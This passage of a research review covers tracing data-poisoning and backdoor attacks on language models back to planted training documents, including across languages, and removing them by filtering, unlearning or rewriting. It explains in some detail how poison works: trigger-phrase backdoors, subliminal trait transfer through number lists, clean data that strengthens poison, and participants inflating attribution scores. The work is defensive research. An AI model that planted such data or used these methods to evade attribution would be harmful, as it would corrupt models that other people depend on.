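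| RepT | One output | No, but it compares activations | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Confirmed unsafe examples | No | No |
| Paulo and colleagues | Many answers, weighted by harmfulness | No | No |
| DebugLM | The prompt and response | No | No |

The closest thing to a multilingual test is a data filter that doesn't trace outputs. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) scored over 400,000 fine-tuning examples in up to 65 languages by comparing their activations with those of known safe and unsafe examples. The most useful layers only partly overlapped across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 mattered for many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean. Their filter, MMSafe, therefore combines one shared layer with others chosen for each language.

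When four models were fine-tuned on the 20% of examples that each method rated safest, MMSafe reduced harmful responses by 61% on average compared with choosing examples at random. A similar filter that used only one layer reduced them by 55%, and a gradient comparison by 33%. Activations can therefore help find risky data in a multilingual collection, although the gain from using several layers was modest.

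These figures combine all the languages, so they don't show whether examples in one language caused harmful answers in another. To find out, the researchers could remove only the flagged English examples, retrain the models, and count the harmful answers in each of the other languages.

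## Can investigators trace a poisoning attack back to its documents?

Investigators can often trace a poisoning attack back to its documents in small models. Researchers have found nearly all the planted examples in some tests with speech and text classifiers, and in a 2026 test with a code-completion model. The methods are much less reliable when the planted data look harmless. None of these tests involved documents planted in one language that caused a failure in another.

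Suppose a cinnamon seller planted the forty supplement pages, posting them on several websites under different names. The seller wrote them in English because anyone investigating a Turkish answer would probably search Turkish pages first.

### The investigator starts with one bad answer

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes such an investigator's task. She works for the developer or a trusted third party, so she has the model, its training data and its training code. She also has one confirmed failure, here the Turkish answer. She doesn't know how the attack worked or how many documents it involved. The attacker may control up to half of the training data and knows that an investigation is possible. The failure may also be one of the many mistakes that models make without being poisoned.

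Precision and recall measure how well the investigator does. Precision is the share of the documents she flags that the attacker planted, and recall is the share of the planted documents that she flags. If the attacker planted 40 documents and she flags 50, including 30 of the planted ones, her precision is 60% and her recall is 75%.

When a tracing method has low precision, many of the pages it flags belong to people who did nothing wrong, and who may lose a contract or end up in court. High precision is hard to achieve in a large corpus. A method that wrongly flags one innocent document in a million will flag about 1,000 in a corpus of a billion. If an attacker planted forty pages and the method also finds all of them, its precision is still only about 4%.

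Low recall leaves poison in the data, and the ten pages she missed may be enough to teach the model the claim again. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on a fairly simple image backdoor, in which removing a random half of the planted images and retraining did not eliminate the backdoor. Low recall can also let an accomplice escape if several people planted documents together.

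To identify the attacker, investigators need records of where each poisoned document came from, such as which data vendor supplied it, even if they have a perfect list of the documents.

### Clustering and pruning clears the innocent first

Poisoning usually works through many examples that each contribute little. Shan and colleagues think this is why influence functions did badly in their tests. On a simple backdoor in a small image classifier, precision and recall were both below 69%. For a classifier trained on the larger ImageNet collection, the calculation timed out after 15 days on four GPUs.

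Their own procedure sorts the training examples into clusters by how they affect the model's parameters. It then uses a fast form of unlearning to identify clusters that didn't contribute to the attack, since unlearning one of these shouldn't weaken the attack. The procedure discards those clusters, sorts the remaining examples again, and repeats until only the examples that caused the failure are left.

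Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across six kinds of attack. All the tests used image classifiers or malware detectors, which choose from a fixed set of labels.

The clustering could be a weak point in a multilingual corpus. If a document's language strongly affects how it changes the parameters, the supplement pages might be grouped with thousands of unrelated English pages. If the seller had also planted Arabic versions, those might end up in other clusters, and the investigator would have to find both sets. This is a guess, because the tests included nothing comparable to language.

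### Renormalized influence finds poison the model learned too well

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, first tested four standard influence methods on a case that should have been easy. They trained classifiers to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photos, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". The classifiers then labeled every new handwritten zero an airplane. When the researchers used the four methods to find the training images responsible, none of the methods consistently ranked the zeros in its top five, and influence functions ranked photos of frogs highest.

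The zeros were so easy to learn that the model's loss on them fell to almost nothing, often several orders of magnitude below its loss on the photos. Their gradients and scores were therefore tiny too. Yu and colleagues found the same problem with well-learned facts.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's solution is to divide each gradient by its length. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A planted page's gradient has length 0.01 and points in a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.8, while an unrelated page's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05. The plain dot product gives the planted page a score of 0.008 and the unrelated page 0.05. After the division, the planted page scores 0.8 and the unrelated page still scores 0.05.

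Their best version, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), is TracIn with cosine similarity, much like the method that Choenni and colleagues later used on multilingual classifiers. Using several checkpoints makes evasion harder. An attacker can craft documents whose gradients look harmless at the end of training, but the attack works only if those documents push the model toward the attacker's goal at some point during training.

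One text attack hid 50 poisoned examples among 67,349 snippets of movie reviews to make a classifier with 125 million parameters misclassify a chosen phrase. GAS ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly. It did equally well on a speech backdoor, in which a burst of noise made the model classify a spoken digit as the next one. On two image attacks, it found most of the planted images.

Influence scores can also reveal which outputs an attacker was targeting. Most outputs have many weak influences and few strong ones, but a targeted output has an unusual cluster of very strong ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far each document's score lies above the median, in units of the typical spread. They use measures of center and spread that a few extreme scores can't distort, because otherwise the planted documents' high scores would inflate both and make those documents look normal.

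Once they have a target, they remove the documents with the most extreme scores, retrain, and check whether the failure is gone. If it isn't, they recalculate the scores and remove more. This way, they don't need to know in advance how many documents to look for. However, an attacker could exploit the process by planting data that causes the developer to delete too much. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest setting a limit on deletions, after which a person takes over.

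For the Ankara chatbot, each round would require retraining a large model. GAS also uses cosine similarity, which is weak at matching Turkish queries to English sources.

### Delta-Influence looks for influence that collapses

Instead of asking which documents have high influence, *Δ-Influence* asks which ones lose it when the failure changes. The investigator starts with one image that the model misclassified because of the attack. She makes many altered copies, each with a random label and some ordinary distortion, such as blurring or rotation. For each training image, she then calculates:

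change = influence on the altered copy − influence on the original

In one test with 125 planted images and 49,875 clean ones, every planted image lost influence with each alteration shown. The clean images had no clear pattern, although some lost a lot of influence with a particular alteration. The method therefore flags an image only if its influence drops sharply for nearly all the altered copies. Changing the label was essential, and the distortions mainly reduced false alarms.

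Li and colleagues tested *Δ-Influence* on three attacks on small image classifiers. They calculated influence with EK-FAC, which on its own found few of the planted images and flagged many clean ones. Removing the images that *Δ-Influence* flagged undid the attacks more effectively than removing those flagged by any of five other detection methods.

Text has no exact equivalent of blurring, but an investigator could reword the mother's question and replace the cinnamon answer with other Turkish replies. This might help across languages for the same reason that subtracting a contrasting answer might. In the three-direction example, replacing the answer changes the query from (1,0,1) to (0,0,1). The English source's dot product falls from 1 to 0, while the timetable's stays at 2, so only the source loses influence. Nobody seems to have tested this method on a language model.

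### A second score can help clear the innocent

Some innocent sources look guilty because they have a lot of data on the subject the attack targets. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in parameter updates instead of their data. If the attack makes the model answer "dog", innocent participants with many dog pictures also get high influence scores.

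Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score for each participant, using a random input labeled "dog". Innocent participants with many dog pictures score highly on both inputs, while attackers score highly only on the real failure. The researchers also found that clustering-and-pruning and GAS performed worse when the training data were unbalanced, even in ordinary training without separate participants.

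This is a warning for multilingual searches because web text is extremely unbalanced between languages. A large Turkish hospital site might influence almost any Turkish medical answer. Scoring the site on an unrelated medical answer as well would show that its influence isn't specific to cinnamon.

### Tracing backdoored code by what it does

The most realistic of these tests involves models that complete a programmer's code. In July 2026, Gao, Quan and colleagues, in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, introduced CodeTracer, which looks for planted files after a user reports an unsafe completion. They fine-tuned code models on 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 planted ones. CodeTracer works in three stages:

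1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the unsafe completion and writes a "fingerprint", which describes what the code does wrong and how an attacker might disguise it.
2. An encoder built for code compares the unsafe snippet with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 most similar files.
3. GPT-4.1 reads each of these files and decides whether it does the same unsafe thing as the fingerprint.

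Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. Removing the files it flagged reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. Tracing a completion took under a minute and cost about 33 cents. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files and against attackers who padded their code or added comments to mislead GPT-4.1.

The ten other methods in the main comparison did far worse. The clustering method by Shan and colleagues missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files. But several of the others were built for different jobs, such as finding which passage in a prompt led to an answer, so beating them is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues also ruled out gradient methods such as GAS because companies don't usually store gradients during training, though an investigator who has the final model can calculate new ones.

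False accusations remain a problem. In one case, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files, a false positive rate that the paper rounds to 0.00. But there were only 20 planted files, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Some of those clean files may contain the same unsafe code because a programmer made an honest mistake. CodeTracer never examines the fine-tuned model, so it can't determine whether a file affected the model. It also relies on the report being genuine, and someone could invent an unsafe completion to get a rival's code removed. Gao and colleagues recommend having a person review reports.

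CodeTracer might be the easiest of these procedures to adapt to several languages. A fingerprint could be "claims that cinnamon can replace insulin", a multilingual encoder could collect candidates, and a language model could read both the English and Turkish ones. CodeTracer would probably reject the hospital page, but it would also flag a blogger who sincerely believes the claim, and it wouldn't show whether the blogger or the seller had influenced the chatbot.

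### Which procedures need the poison to resemble the failure?

Only CodeTracer needs the planted documents to show the same behavior as the failure in a form that a reader could recognize. The others work from the model's parameters, but most still need some hidden similarity:

| Procedure | What it relies on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering and pruning | Planted examples change the parameters in similar ways | Images, malware |
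| GAS | The document's gradient points the same way as the query's | Text, speech, images |
| *Δ-Influence* | The document loses influence when the query changes | Images |
| CodeTracer | The document and the output do the same unsafe thing | Python code |

A difference in language could weaken any of these links, as well as representation gradient tracing, which partly compares the model's internal representations of the prompts.

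Investigators can skip computing gradients and search the training documents for the trigger. If every planted document contains the same odd phrase, a word search for it will find them all, whatever language they are in. But the investigator has to know which part of the prompt was the trigger, and the seller's pages don't contain a trigger.

### Poison can look harmless to every reader

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. For example, researchers train a "teacher" model to prefer dogs and have it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists then names dogs as its favorite animal more often. The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. An attacker could arrange this if the victim is fine-tuning a public model.

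The lists contain nothing about dogs, so reading them won't help an investigator, and neither will BM25 or CodeTracer. Attribution is the obvious alternative because it can score a document by its effect on the model, regardless of the document's content. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well this works.

They used models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, with three animals for each. They scored the lists with EK-FAC, cosine similarity between gradients, and that similarity minus the average score for 16 other animals. They then trained one student on the highest-scoring tenth of the data and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. If a method worked, the first student would name the animal much more often than the second.

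When the methods scored whole lists, the difference was often substantial for Qwen and weak for Llama. For OLMo it was close to zero, except when the animal was a dog. Scoring each token separately worked better. With token-level scoring, EK-FAC produced a difference in all nine combinations of model and animal, ranging from 25% to 130% of the effect of training on the full dataset. The two cosine methods had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

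Even within the same model, tracing worked better for some traits than others. In Qwen, the top-scoring 10% of tokens for the dog trait had the same effect as the whole dataset, but EK-FAC separated influential tokens from the others less clearly for the elephant trait. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

A better method in most token-level tests was to look for "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. But this requires several comparison teachers, which an investigator can't build without knowing what the attacker wanted.

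An investigator can read a flagged page that says cinnamon can replace insulin and see that the score makes sense, but she has only the score when the flagged document is a list of numbers. Accusing anyone on that basis would be irresponsible, because the same method can fail on another model or another animal, and she can't tell whether it worked without retraining.

### Adding clean data can make poison stronger

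In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen an attack, although developers might expect it to weaken one.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user named Michael. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so no training example contained a German word. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when control prompts used another name or no name.

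The extra training wasn't the reason, because the same 5,000 lists still had no effect when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as in the mixture. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. In a similar experiment on harmful behavior, the poisoned data were examples of cheating on tasks under an unusual instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

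Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model tends to connect German with the number task, and nothing happens in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without Michael or the German-speaking teacher, so the model connects German with Michael instead. Their simple statistical model estimates how much of the trait the student shows in a conversation that mentions Michael:

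share of trait = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a is how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task, and c is how hard it is to connect the trait with the name. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The formula reproduces the overall pattern but not every result. For example, it can't explain why a very large number of poisoned lists worked on their own in another model.

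This could mislead an investigator in two ways. If she suspects the 5,000 lists and tests them by training a model on them alone, she will conclude that they are harmless. The clean lists are also a counterfactual cause of the German answers, which would disappear without them, so even a perfect measure of influence could implicate whoever supplied those lists. Clustering and pruning might also wrongly implicate the clean lists, since unlearning them could weaken the attack.

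### Participants can manipulate their scores

An attacker who expects an investigation could also try to change the attribution scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible in federated learning. One participant added a small amount of synthetic data to its training, chosen to make its updates look especially valuable. Its attribution score rose, most of the honest participants' shares fell, and the shared model stayed about as accurate as before.

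That participant wanted credit, which matters when payment depends on attribution. The experiment shows that a score can change without a corresponding change in what a participant contributed, so an investigator shouldn't treat the score as tamper-proof evidence. It doesn't show that a poisoner could lower its own score or shift the blame to someone else.

### Gaperon offers a test with two languages

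A public test case for cross-language tracing may already exist. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers planted harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

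Each backdoor came from 25,600 planted samples, which the models trained on only once. The samples were English texts that contained the trigger and then continued in the other language. The smallest model switched languages in about 90% of tests and the largest in about 99%, so the backdoors survived training on trillions of other tokens.

Godey and colleagues measured how often the triggers worked but don't report using attribution to trace the behavior back to the planted samples. It's unclear whether anyone else has done so since.

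The test would be a good check for false positives because there are two backdoors. When the model switches to German, a precise method should flag the samples with the German trigger but not the very similar ones with the French trigger. The corpus also contains ordinary translated texts, which may have helped the models learn to move between languages. Instead of searching the whole corpus, researchers could start by mixing the planted samples with a few million ordinary documents and seeing which rank highest.

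This search would be easier than the one in Ankara, though. The planted samples contain the language of the output as well as the trigger, so a word search for the three Latin words should find them immediately. The developers also planted 130 entries of invented facts, which could be a harder test. If those entries are only in English, researchers could ask about them in French and try to trace any correct answers back to the English text.

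## Does removing the traced documents remove the behavior in every language?

Removing the traced documents often leaves the behavior in place in some languages. A 2024 experiment planted falsehoods in a model in a language other than English. Unlearning them in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions, but only about half of those in the original language. Unlearning them in both languages removed nearly all the false answers in every language tested. No published study appears to have traced the documents, unlearned them and retested the model across languages.

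Suppose the Ankara investigator has a list of suspect pages. The developer can use it in three ways:

- **Filter and retrain:** delete the pages and train the model again.
- **Unlearn:** make the finished model forget the pages.
- **Rewrite and retrain:** keep the pages but change what they teach.

Retraining a large chatbot is expensive, but its effects can be hard to undo. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered biological risk material out of pretraining data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 300 million tokens of biorisk papers. The filtered models learned from the papers but still scored noticeably lower on a test of hazardous biology than models trained on unfiltered data.

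### Two ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, the documents that the model should forget. To protect the model's other abilities, the developer usually trains normally on a retain set at the same time:

θ_new = θ + η ∇L_forget − η ∇L_retain

Here η is the learning rate, and the two L's are the losses on the forget set and the retain set. The forget loss can rise indefinitely, so the developer has to stop training before the model becomes unusable.

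The effect of one small unlearning step on an answer depends on the same dot product that TracIn uses. In the three-direction example, the English source's gradient is (1,2,0). Its dot product is 3 with the English query's gradient, (1,1,0), and 1 with the Turkish query's gradient, (1,0,1). Unlearning the source would therefore weaken the English answer three times as much as the Turkish one. If real gradients behave this way, a source that is hard to trace from Turkish is also hard to unlearn in Turkish.

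The other approach edits the parameters directly. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on the forget set and another on the retain set. She then moves the original model away from the first copy and toward the second:

θ_new = θ − (θ_forget − θ) + (θ_retain − θ)

A variant called subspace projection looks for a small set of directions in which the parameters store the unwanted content, and removes the model's component along them.

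### Why English-only checks gave false assurance

In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) added a falsehood to each of 100 real news stories. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on 10,000 real articles in English and 2,000 fake ones. Each copy got the fake articles in a different language: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa or Armenian. They then tested the copies in all nine languages with 100 questions about the falsehoods.

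The copies repeated the falsehoods most often when the question was in the language of the fake articles they were trained on, doing so in at least 60 of 100 answers. The copy trained on fake Hausa articles repeated them in 82 answers to Hausa questions, but in at most 11 answers in any other language.

To remove the falsehoods, Lu and Koehn used gradient ascent with a retain set. When the fake articles had been in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When they had been in another language, the results depended on the languages used for unlearning. The table shows the change in the number of false answers:

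| Unlearning in | English questions | Questions in the source language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller drop, sometimes a rise |
| The source language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| 20 unrelated languages | +30% | Not reported separately | +25% | +117% |
| English and the source language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

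After unlearning in English, false answers in the source language dropped at first and then stopped declining, even with more unlearning. A developer who tested only in English would have thought the problem was almost solved. Testing only in the source language after unlearning in that language would have been just as misleading, because the English answers had become slightly worse.

Lu and Koehn suggest that the model retrieved the falsehoods by different routes depending on the language of the question. When asked in a high-resource language, it often answered in English, but when asked in a low-resource language, it often answered partly in the language of the fake articles. Unlearning in one language may have blocked only one of these routes.

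Some of the apparent forgetting may have been damage to the model's general abilities. When the procedure was repeated on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, unlearning in the source language alone cut accuracy on math and science questions from 92% to 67% in English and from 77% to 30% in Chinese. Unlearning in both languages left accuracy at 92% in English and 75% in Chinese.

The results are encouraging for the Ankara case because the forty pages are in English. But Lu and Koehn didn't test Turkish, and their models had learned each falsehood from 20 articles shortly before unlearning it. A claim learned early in pretraining could be harder to remove.

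### An early method weighted languages differently

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, found that unlearning sentences in English barely affected their translations. They proposed LingTea, which unlearns in many languages at once and adjusts how it protects the model's abilities in each:

retain loss = κ × (difference from the original model's predictions) + (1 − κ) × (ordinary training loss)

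The weight κ is the average probability that the original model gives to the tokens of a retained text. The new model mostly learns to imitate the original model when κ is high, and mostly learns from the text itself when κ is low, as it often is in low-resource languages.

Choi and colleagues had BLOOM-3B unlearn 32 sentences in ten languages, then measured how often its top guess for the next token in those sentences was correct. The unlearning method LingTea lowered this accuracy from 36% to 18% in English, from 35% to 21% in other high-resource languages, and from 27% to 17% in low-resource ones. Gradient ascent with a retain set lowered it to 26%, 24% and 15%, respectively. In the low-resource languages, gradient ascent lowered accuracy slightly more than LingTea did, but it also did more damage to the model's predictions on other text.

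Before unlearning, the model's guesses were about as accurate on the 32 sentences as on other sentences, so it doesn't seem to have memorized them. The test therefore shows that LingTea can suppress a text in several languages, but not that it can undo the effect of training on that text.

### Newer tests still find large gaps between languages

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, January 2026) compared seven unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Lizzo and Heck translated it into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. The models had to forget 10% of the invented authors.

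TOFU scores forgetting with a statistical test that compares the model's answers with those of a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.1 counts as success. (The paper describes the comparison as one with the original model, but then a high p-value would mean that nothing had changed.) Passing means only that the test detected no significant difference between the two models, not that they are the same.

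In models trained to be multilingual, only UNLEARN, the researchers' own earlier subspace projection method, passed when they unlearned in English and tested in Spanish, or the reverse. After they used it in English on Llama 3, it passed in English (p = 0.26), Spanish (p = 0.20) and Italian (p = 0.25), but failed in Hindi (p = 0.04). It passed in Hindi written in Latin letters (p = 0.17), so the script seems to matter. General ability in Hindi fell by about 30%. Unlearning in Hindi did not remove the facts in English.

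Lizzo and Heck also separated the directions shared across languages from those specific to one language. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's directions mostly affected that language.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) used TOFU in ten languages and found that a version of gradient ascent can also transfer between some of them. The original model gave the English answers to be forgotten a probability of 0.98, and a model that had never trained on them gave 0.09. Unlearning in French lowered the probability to 0.12, but unlearning in Hindi lowered it only to 0.71. Unlearning in English lowered the probability of the French answers from 0.96 to 0.13, with little loss of general ability in French. The failures of gradient methods in the other January study may therefore partly reflect its settings or its stricter test.

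These tests translate the same facts into every language. A test in *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to the Ankara case, because the model never sees the facts in some of the languages used to question it. The researchers taught Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented people in four languages, had the models unlearn some of those people in the same four languages, then asked about them in four others. One version taught the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the other in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. The full benchmark covers 12 languages.

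LingTea beat three general-purpose methods in 58 of 84 comparisons in the training languages and in 72 of 84 in the held-out languages. But the best method could still leave most of the facts in place. Here is how often the models answered correctly about the forgotten people, before and after LingTea unlearned 3% of the 200:

| Model and script of the training languages | Training languages | Held-out languages |
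|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Latin | 100% → 92% | 80% → 71% |
| Gemma, non-Latin | 100% → 97% | 80% → 75% |
| Qwen, Latin | 100% → 35% | 41% → 16% |
| Qwen, non-Latin | 100% → 5% | 27% → 5% |

In the first row, the average probability of the correct answer fell by half in the training languages, but Gemma still answered 92% of the questions correctly. The researchers tuned each method to preserve at least 90% of the probability of facts about the other people, so stronger forgetting might have been possible if they had allowed more damage to those facts. Scores on a separate multilingual question-answering test changed little.

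Unlearning can also make a fact reappear in another language. Before unlearning, one model answered an English question with "wolves". Afterward, it still answered in English but used the Spanish word *lobos*. A check for "wolves" would have counted the fact as forgotten. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) had already shown that metrics based on matching a reference answer can fail after English-only unlearning. For the cinnamon claim, a check that searches Turkish replies for *tarçın* could miss a reply that says *cinnamon*.

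### Rewriting examples can do more than deleting them

Filtering can fail even in one language. Rosser and Lee (*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, July 2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to filter out seven behaviors, including bold formatting, refusals, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, probes and an AI judge, then removed the top 10% and retrained the model.

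For most of the behaviors, removing the traced examples worked no better than removing random ones. Refusal was the exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from validating feelings. Training on coding problems alone also produced many of the behaviors, so Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned them earlier and that almost any assistant training brought them out.

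If the Ankara chatbot learned the cinnamon claim in pretraining, removing fine-tuning examples might fail for the same reason.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues asked whether influence scores pick the wrong examples or whether deletion is just a weak way to use them. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. The behavior they studied was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC influence scores to select the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that seemed to encourage this behavior most and the 1,600 that seemed to discourage it most.

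Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight in training, did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. It sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Rewriting was more effective. The researchers kept each question but replaced the response with a short statement that the model couldn't answer reliably. The table shows how often the retrained models correctly declined unanswerable questions:

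| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Influence scores therefore helped choose which examples to rewrite. Rankings from the 1-billion-parameter model usually worked better than random selection on the other three models too, so a developer might be able to save compute by scoring examples with a small model.

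Rewriting training examples also made OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests more often. On one set of jailbreak prompts, its safety score rose from 79% to 88% when the researchers rewrote the examples that most encouraged refusal, and stayed at about 80% when they rewrote random ones. Deleting the examples that most discouraged refusal left the score at 78%. But rewriting also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on XSTest fell from 52% to 25%.

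The pattern was similar in the OLMo 2 preference data, where swapping the labels on the traced pairs cut the harmful behavior by 78% and deleting the pairs cut it by 63%. But rewriting an example also trains the model on something new, so a large effect doesn't show that the original example caused the behavior. Luo and colleagues report no results by language, and nobody seems to have tested whether rewriting English examples changes answers in Turkish.

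### Ten sources, six found

The result of any of these remedies depends on which documents attribution finds. Suppose ten documents taught the chatbot the cinnamon claim: five in English, three in German and two in Arabic. The investigator traces the Turkish answer and flags eight documents. Six are true sources, five of them English and one German. The other two are the Turkish hospital page and the bilingual recipes. Her recall is 60% and her precision is 75%.

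| Remedy | The four missed sources | The hospital page |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and retrain | Can teach the claim again | The new model loses a correction |
| Unlearn | The claim may remain, especially in German and Arabic | The model becomes less likely to give the correction |
| Rewrite and retrain | Still teach the claim | A careful editor leaves it alone |

Deleting or unlearning the recipes could make the chatbot slightly worse at connecting English and Turkish.

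As a rough illustration, suppose each source pushes the Turkish answer one unit toward the false claim and the hospital page pushes it one unit away. The total is 10 − 1 = 9. Deleting all eight flagged documents leaves the four missed sources, for a total of 4. If someone reads the list first and deletes everything on it except the hospital page, the total is 3. If they instead rewrite the six true sources to say that cinnamon can't replace insulin, and each then pushes one unit away from the claim, the total is 4 − 6 − 1 = −3.

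Real effects don't add up this neatly, but the example shows why rewriting might work with an incomplete list when deletion fails, as it did with the image backdoor cited in *Δ-Influence*.

Rosser and Lee also measured what happens when a list is incomplete. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, then had each method choose 6,000 to remove:

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
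|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the risky examples than the activation comparison did, but removing the examples it selected left twice as much misalignment. Recall therefore doesn't fully predict how well removal will work.

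Unlearning has an advantage here because the forget set doesn't have to contain the original documents. Lu and Koehn used newly written articles that contained the same falsehoods. For a specific claim like the one about cinnamon, the developer could write new examples if she knew which languages the sources were in, but she would know only about English and German, not Arabic. Guessing could be risky, since unlearning in 20 unrelated languages made the false answers more common.

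Lu and Koehn also found a way to identify a source language without finding the documents. They translated false answers into each language and measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. In the model trained on Armenian fakes, the Armenian translations had a perplexity of 1.3, compared with 6.9 in the original Llama 3. An investigator could test the cinnamon claim the same way if she had a similar model that had never learned it. The signal would probably be much weaker for ten documents in a huge pretraining corpus.

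Writing new examples is harder when the problem is a general tendency, such as talking people out of medical treatment, or when someone asks a developer to remove a song or book without knowing which documents contain it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* and found that choosing documents by shared words or exact matches often suppressed the content only weakly.

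### The full chain is still untested

The multilingual unlearning experiments by Lu and Koehn, Choi and colleagues, Lizzo and Heck, and Hwang and colleagues all began with content the researchers had chosen, so the researchers didn't have to find the sources first. Luo and colleagues, and Rosser and Lee, did start from attribution scores, but they retrained their models instead of unlearning and didn't compare languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) extends unlearning tests to 174 languages, which could help check whether a behavior is gone in every language.

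To test tracing and unlearning together, researchers could plant a false claim in German and Arabic training documents, trace it from a Turkish answer, and unlearn only the documents that the attribution method finds. They would then ask about the claim in every language the model handles well, including languages in which no documents were planted or unlearned. Repeating the unlearning with all the planted documents would show whether any remaining false answers came from poor attribution or poor unlearning. Unlearning as many random documents as the method found would show whether attribution had helped.
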